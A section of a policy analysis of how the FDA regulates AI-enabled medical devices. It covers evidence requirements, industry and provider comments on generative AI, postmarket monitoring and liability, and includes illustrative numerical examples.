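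The FDA may soon have to apply its approach to generative products to Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports. On 27 November the company announced that the FDA had designated the software a breakthrough device (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). If the FDA authorizes it, the evidence the agency accepts could influence other companies before the agency issues any guidance. Covington notes that the FDA began accepting predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized them.

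### Guidance on submissions and on software outside FDA review

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on what companies should submit when they apply to sell an AI-enabled device (Bloomberg Law, *Drug, Medical Device Makers Get FDA Draft Guidance on AI Usage*, 2025). The draft recommended postmarket monitoring plans. Such recommendations can improve an application, but they do not make 510(k) clearance a test of patient outcomes.

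The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support helps determine which programs need FDA review. According to Arnold & Porter, two of the agency's main considerations are whether the software supports a clinician's judgment or replaces it, and whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A program that lists treatment options and shows the guideline behind each one is more likely to fall outside FDA review than one that gives an unexplained instruction.

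The FDA requires no premarket evidence for software outside the device rules, however serious the consequences of an error. Generative AI makes this boundary harder to apply because a conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction. The discussion paper does not change the guidance, but Crowell & Moring advises companies that have treated their generative tools as exempt to reconsider, especially if patients use them.

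Some generative products already reach patients without the usual review. Dexcom added personalized wellness recommendations to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024, and told MedTech Dive that the feature did not need a premarket submission. Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone, is taking part in the TEMPO pilot.

### What the FDA could require without a new law

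The FDA could use its existing powers to require more evidence for particular kinds of device. It can write special controls for a Class II device type, as it did for the heart software described earlier, and the law allows those controls to include postmarket surveillance and patient registries. It can also order surveillance of a Class II or III device whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Such an order can apply to a product already on sale, so it could cover some of the devices in the August study.

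The agency can also move a device type into Class III, where companies need premarket approval. It did so with surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, which had reached the market through 510(k). After thousands of reports of complications, the FDA ordered manufacturers to study the mesh in 2012, moved it to Class III in 2016 and told the remaining companies to stop selling it in 2019 because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough. A shortage of trials would be a weaker reason to reclassify AI software than the complications were to reclassify mesh.

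Requiring an outcome trial for every 510(k) device would be much harder. By law, the FDA may request only the information it needs to decide whether a device is substantially equivalent to its predicate, and it must consider the least burdensome way of getting that information. If the predicate never had an outcome trial, the agency would struggle to argue that a very similar product needs one. The trial requirement Abulibdeh and colleagues want for all Class II and III AI devices would therefore probably need an act of Congress.

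Lenz thinks the discussion paper's ideas for testing devices before sale fit within existing processes, but the FDA may need new authority to carry out its ideas for monitoring. Under current quality rules, a change to a device's design triggers new checks. A device's performance can drift without a design change, so those rules may not be enough to make a company keep testing it.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that do a doctor's work, and they expect confusion among regulators. The states license doctors, so a program that diagnoses and prescribes on its own could fall under both state licensing and FDA regulation.

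While he headed the FDA's device center, Jeffrey Shuren concluded that the agency needed new legislation. *US regulatory system criticized for approving AI medical devices without transparency* quotes him as saying "we're going to have to change federal law" because the framework for these technologies was almost 50 years old.

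## What industry and provider groups told the FDA

The direct responses to the August study described so far came from physicians and the medical and trade press. None came from a device maker, the trade association AdvaMed or MITA, which represents makers of imaging equipment. A company may still have responded in a letter or interview that drew little attention. But a single company would have little reason to defend 1,357 devices, most of them made by other firms. A company with an outcome trial that the count missed, as HeartFlow arguably has, would gain more by advertising that trial than by defending the whole group.

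These groups commented more on the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, which drew more than 500 comments, RAPS reported. Patients, health care providers and medical technology firms all responded, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The study had been out for two months when comments closed on 19 October, so any of them could have cited it. But the FDA had asked about generative AI, which hardly any of the devices in the study use. A comment that does not mention the study is evidence of its author's views on proof and responsibility, but only indirect evidence of their view of the finding that three devices were tested on patient outcomes.

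### The risk grid

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) is a business federation whose members include device makers, foundation model developers and health systems. Its letter of 19 October supports the FDA's idea of rating a generative device by how independently it acts and how much harm an error could cause. The letter's introduction and risk section do not mention the August study.

ATA Action, the advocacy affiliate of the American Telemedicine Association, also backs the two axes (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). It wants the FDA to regulate products by their clinical function and risk, whatever technology they contain. The Chamber makes a similar but narrower argument that the use of generative AI should not by itself determine whether software counts as a medical device.

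The Chamber mainly objects that the grid is too vague to use. It agrees with the FDA that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive, but it wants the agency to define what makes an output directive. Otherwise two companies could describe similar products differently, and reviewers would have no common standard for judging them. The Chamber asks the FDA to work with industry, clinicians and standards bodies to develop objective criteria and worked examples from several fields of medicine.

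The Chamber also worries about sharp jumps in evidence requirements between neighboring parts of the grid. If a slightly more directive product needed far more evidence, companies would design their products to stay just below the boundary. For example, a chatbot's maker might replace "call an ambulance now" with a paragraph about the possible causes of chest pain, which would lower the product's rating but make it more dangerous. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. That is sensible for the amount of testing, but some jumps are unavoidable because a company either has to run a prospective study or does not.

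The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to limit the grid's legal effect. It accepts that a device's position on the grid could influence how much evidence its maker needs, but does not want that position to determine the device's legal class, whether a predicate is available or which route to market the company must take. It argues that existing law governs those decisions, so the FDA should not accidentally create a second classification system.

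The legal point is sound, but the limit would weaken the grid. The FDA faces restrictions on what it may request in a 510(k) review, so a high rating alone might not let reviewers demand an outcome trial. They would have more freedom if the same rating could move a product to De Novo review or premarket approval.

### How much evidence a company needs before sale

All the groups whose positions are public in any detail favor requirements that vary with risk. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for "risk-based oversight" that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. In an earlier letter to the FDA, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked for risk-based guidance that would be "flexible enough to promote safe and responsible innovation." This agreement is limited, because a group can endorse the principle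 without saying which products need a trial.

The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment or shift leadership in medical AI to other countries. It says the risk runs "in either direction," which implies that rules can be too loose as well as too strict. The warning includes no estimate of the delay or the lost investment. The rapid growth in authorizations shows that the current rules have not stopped companies from selling conventional AI devices. Regulatory uncertainty could explain why there are almost no generative ones, but the technology is also newer and harder to test.

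#### Testing tasks or testing competence

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the FDA's proposal to assess a device's "competency," the approach modeled on the training of doctors. It fears the word implies a general, humanlike ability. It would rather have devices tested on the specific tasks they must perform, such as gathering information, suggesting suitable treatments and recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. It says the results should show where the device is and isn't reliable and what uncertainties remain.

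The two approaches have much in common, because the FDA's list of benchmarks includes gathering information and recognizing emergencies. The Chamber is right that a buyer could misread a certificate of competence, because a radiology program that passed a broad exam might still be poor at the task a hospital bought it for.

Testing tasks separately doesn't show how often a chatbot gets a whole conversation right. Suppose it must do five things correctly in a conversation, and it succeeds at each one 95% of the time. It gets all five right in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of conversations if the failures are independent, and in 95% if the failures all fall in the same conversations. It could therefore pass every separate test and still make a mistake with nearly one patient in four. Finding the actual rate requires testing whole conversations, which the FDA has said it wants.

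The Chamber also asks regulators to count both kinds of error in urgent cases. A device can fail to send a patient for care they need (under-escalation) or send one who does not need it (over-escalation). Suppose 100 of 10,000 people who consult a chatbot have an emergency, and the company can choose between two settings.

| | Cautious setting | Relaxed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 98 | 90 |
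| Emergencies missed | 2 | 10 |
| Other patients sent to hospital | 1,980 | 495 |

The cautious setting catches eight more emergencies but leads to 1,485 more unnecessary visits, or about 186 for each extra emergency caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the missed emergencies are and how crowded the hospitals are, which accuracy figures don't measure. A study that followed the patients would help, partly because it could show how many of them took the chatbot's advice.

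#### Tools for patients and tests in shadow mode

The FDA is considering higher risk ratings for tools that patients use themselves, but the Chamber opposes treating all such tools as riskier. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a later appointment with one that tells a patient to change a medication immediately. It argues that the rating should depend on how a tool's output leads to a medical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first.

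That is a fair distinction, but a company would have to show that patients wait for the review before acting. Someone who reads at home that a drug can damage the kidneys may stop taking it weeks before seeing a doctor. The company could check by asking users what they did between reading the output and going to the appointment. This study would be fairly quick and cheap, and would be better evidence of the risk than the product's label.

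The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to give examples of when shadow-mode testing might be reliable enough to support an application. It suggests such tests could provide evidence about performance, risk and how well a device fits into clinical work. The claim about fit is doubtful, because staff don't see the device's output in shadow mode, so the tests can't show how they will react to it.

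#### The care patients would otherwise get

ATA Action's most substantial argument is that the FDA should compare an AI device with the care a patient would realistically receive without it. In rural and low-income areas, the alternative may be a wait of several months or no care at all. Joe Nye, who heads the group's federal government relations, told Pennic that AI could expand access to care if the rules were "clear, proportionate, and built to last."

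In a hypothetical example, software examines photographs of suspicious moles from 1,000 people, 40 of whom have skin cancer. It catches 80% of the cancers, while a dermatologist would catch 95%.

| | Where everyone sees a dermatologist | Where half never get an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the dermatologist finds | 38 | 19 |
| Cancers the software finds | 32 | 32 |

Using the software instead of the dermatologist would mean six more missed cancers in the first location and 13 more detected in the second. A regulator that compared the software only with a specialist would reject a product that could help many people. But an FDA authorization normally applies across the country, so the product could also spread to places where it makes care worse. The agency could reduce that risk by limiting the authorized use to patients who cannot see a specialist promptly, although hospitals might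 not follow the limit.

Most AI devices are reviewed against a predicate device, not the idealized doctor's visit that Pennic's article presents as the traditional benchmark. ATA Action's proposal to measure them against realistic care would therefore change more than it seems to. It would require a comparison group, so ATA Action's argument for easier market access also supports outcome trials like those Abulibdeh and colleagues want.

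### What could wait until after sale

The FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring later. Industry and clinicians had already disagreed about whether the agency's existing powers were adequate for generative AI, in comments that followed a November 2024 meeting of its digital health advisers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). AdvaMed said the agency already had sufficient tools to oversee these products before and after sale. The American College of Radiology, which represents many of the doctors who use AI devices, said the FDA needed to update its pathways.

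AdvaMed and the radiologists took these positions more than a year and a half before the discussion paper came out. AdvaMed can cite the FDA's existing powers over special controls and surveillance. Lenz's doubts about the agency's authority over monitoring somewhat support the radiologists' position.

AdvaMed (2025) told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October that it wanted clear and consistent rules across the FDA, Medicare and the federal health IT office. This is compatible with its earlier stance, because a company can want regulators to explain their existing powers without wanting them to have new ones.

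ATA Action wants the FDA to use predetermined change control plans for generative devices. It also calls for federal-state sandboxes, which generally let companies try out products for a limited time under relaxed rules and closer supervision. Like the TEMPO pilot, a sandbox could produce evidence about patient outcomes only if regulators required a comparison group.

Supporters of letting companies sell first argue that people die when a product that works is delayed. Opponents reply that a product that doesn't work can do harm for years if nobody finishes the trial. For example, suppose a new device has a 60% chance of working and preventing 100 deaths a year, and a 40% chance of misleading doctors and causing 50 deaths a year. A one-year trial would reliably show whether it works.

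| Policy | Average net deaths prevented over five years |
|---|---|
| Sell now and never run the trial | 200 |
| Run the trial first and sell only if it succeeds | 240 |
| Sell now, run the trial in the first year and withdraw the device if it fails | 280 |

Under these assumptions, selling first is best if the trial takes place and the FDA acts on the results, and worst if the trial never happens. The result also depends on how likely the device is to work. If the chance were only 30%, early sale would cause more deaths than it prevented in the first year, so the FDA would do better to wait. The three-phase proposal resembles the bottom row but has no deadline or penalty to keep a company from ending up in the top row.

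### Who should monitor devices in use

Industry groups and hospitals agree that nobody has settled who should do the monitoring. CTA told the FDA that there were "few established protocols" for deciding who should monitor generative tools after deployment, or how. It wanted technology developers, health care organizations and the FDA to work out a system together, and warned against "burdensome regulatory mandates."

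Cooperation has practical advantages, because no single organization has all the necessary information.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the foundation model | Changes to the underlying model | Announce or postpone an update |
| Device maker | Complaints and outputs from many customers | Fix or withdraw the product |
| Hospital | Later diagnoses, local equipment and workflow | Switch the product off |
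| Clinician | The individual patient | Reject an output |

Suppose an update to a foundation model makes a prescribing tool overlook kidney disease in a few patients. Each of 20 hospitals might notice two strange recommendations in a month and dismiss them as isolated mistakes. The tool's maker could recognize a pattern across all 40, but only if the hospitals reported them. It would find the cause sooner if the model's developer had announced the update.

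A voluntary system is weakest when a participant has a reason to avoid finding problems. A vendor may fear that monitoring will reveal a fault it must then correct, and a busy hospital gains little by documenting a vendor's errors. The FDA could let a partnership choose the methods but still require someone to report the results.

The discussion paper leans toward having manufacturers do the monitoring. DHInsights, a digital health publication, quotes it as saying it will be important for manufacturers to consider how to "evaluate and monitor" a generative device and, where applicable, its foundation model. The American Hospital Association had already asked for monitoring standards for vendors in its 2025 letter. It sent the FDA further recommendations on the day comments closed, according to its *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*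 (2026).

Some experts would give more responsibility to the institutions that use the devices. RAPS reported that Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, told an earlier meeting of FDA advisers that local governance was probably more important than national governance "because value sets are often local." For example, a hospice and a trauma center could reasonably want the same tool to give different advice about aggressive treatment. But a miscalculated dose is an error whatever the local values, and a small hospital is poorly placed to discover it. Local committees could decide how to use a device while its maker remained responsible for whether it works as described.

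### Who is responsible when a device errs

Provider groups pressed the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They mainly argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). ATA Action also asked the FDA to hold manufacturers accountable.

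The argument is strong for faults in the product itself. The maker can inspect the program's training data and repeat its validation study, which a doctor cannot do during a ten-minute appointment, and one correction by the maker protects patients in every hospital that uses the program. However, the maker cannot choose a clinic's patients, train its staff or stop a doctor from using the program for something else.

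On 29 October, the American Medical Association published a framework that splits liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). This divides responsibility more evenly than the headline of Vaidya's article suggests. Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, says the framework covers decisions, actions and failures that involve AI, and builds on the association's recent guidance on how organizations should govern AI tools. In *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability*, the association presents clear accountability as a way to protect patients and support innovation.

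The invented software for finding collapsed lungs shows why responsibility can be hard to assign, since the maker, the hospital and the radiologist could all make mistakes in the same case. The maker had tested the software on standard X-rays but not on those taken at the bedside, where it missed a third of cases. Suppose another hospital uses it on bedside X-rays without a silent trial, and a patient dies after the software fails to flag a collapsed lung. The hospital would bear much of the blame if the maker had clearly disclosed that its testing excluded bedside X-rays, but the blame would shift to the maker if it had hidden this. The radiologist would share the blame if they had opened the image and overlooked an obvious collapse.

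#### Credit for human oversight

The disagreement about liability is related to the one about evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants risk ratings to depend partly on whether a qualified person reviews a device's output. A company could then face lighter requirements because a doctor is expected to catch the device's errors. Provider groups can reasonably reply that using the doctor's review to justify less testing shifts part of the company's job to the doctor.

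Researchers can measure how well doctors catch the software's errors. If software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and doctors catch 80% of them, 10 errors affect patients. If doctors come to trust the software and catch only half, 25 errors do. A company that wants credit for human oversight should have to show how often typical users notice its product's mistakes. Such a study would be much smaller than an outcome trial and would also help a court decide whether a doctor could realistically have spotted an error.

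#### Contracts and courts

In its framework, the American Medical Association also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce. In such a clause, one party to a contract agrees to cover certain losses of the other. A vendor with enough bargaining power could use one to make a hospital pay when a patient sues over a software error.

These clauses can affect how much testing a company does. Suppose a product's errors lead to four successful claims a year at $500,000 each, and a $3 million study would let the maker prevent half of them. If the maker pays the claims, the study saves it $1 million a year and covers its cost in three years, but if hospitals pay, the maker saves nothing. Banning the clauses would strengthen the incentive to test, but a small company might go bankrupt after one large judgment and leave the hospital to pay anyway. Requiring vendors to carry insurance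 would reduce that risk but make software more expensive.

The FDA can do only part of what the provider groups want. It can require makers to test their products, report problems and correct them, but courts and contracts largely determine who compensates an injured patient. Some advisers at the meeting RAPS covered questioned whether the agency should be involved in accountability at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

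FDA clearance gives most makers of AI devices limited protection in court. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state lawsuits over the safety of devices with premarket approval. In 1996 it had declined to give the same protection to a device with 510(k) clearance, partly because that process examines equivalence rather than safety. A patient can therefore often sue the maker of a cleared device, but must show that the device caused the injury. That is difficult after a missed diagnosis, because the illness might have had the same outcome even if the software had worked.

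Even a perfect liability system would leave much of the evidence gap in place, because patients have no injury to sue over when a program has no effect on their health. A hospital could pay for such a program for years without any patient suing.
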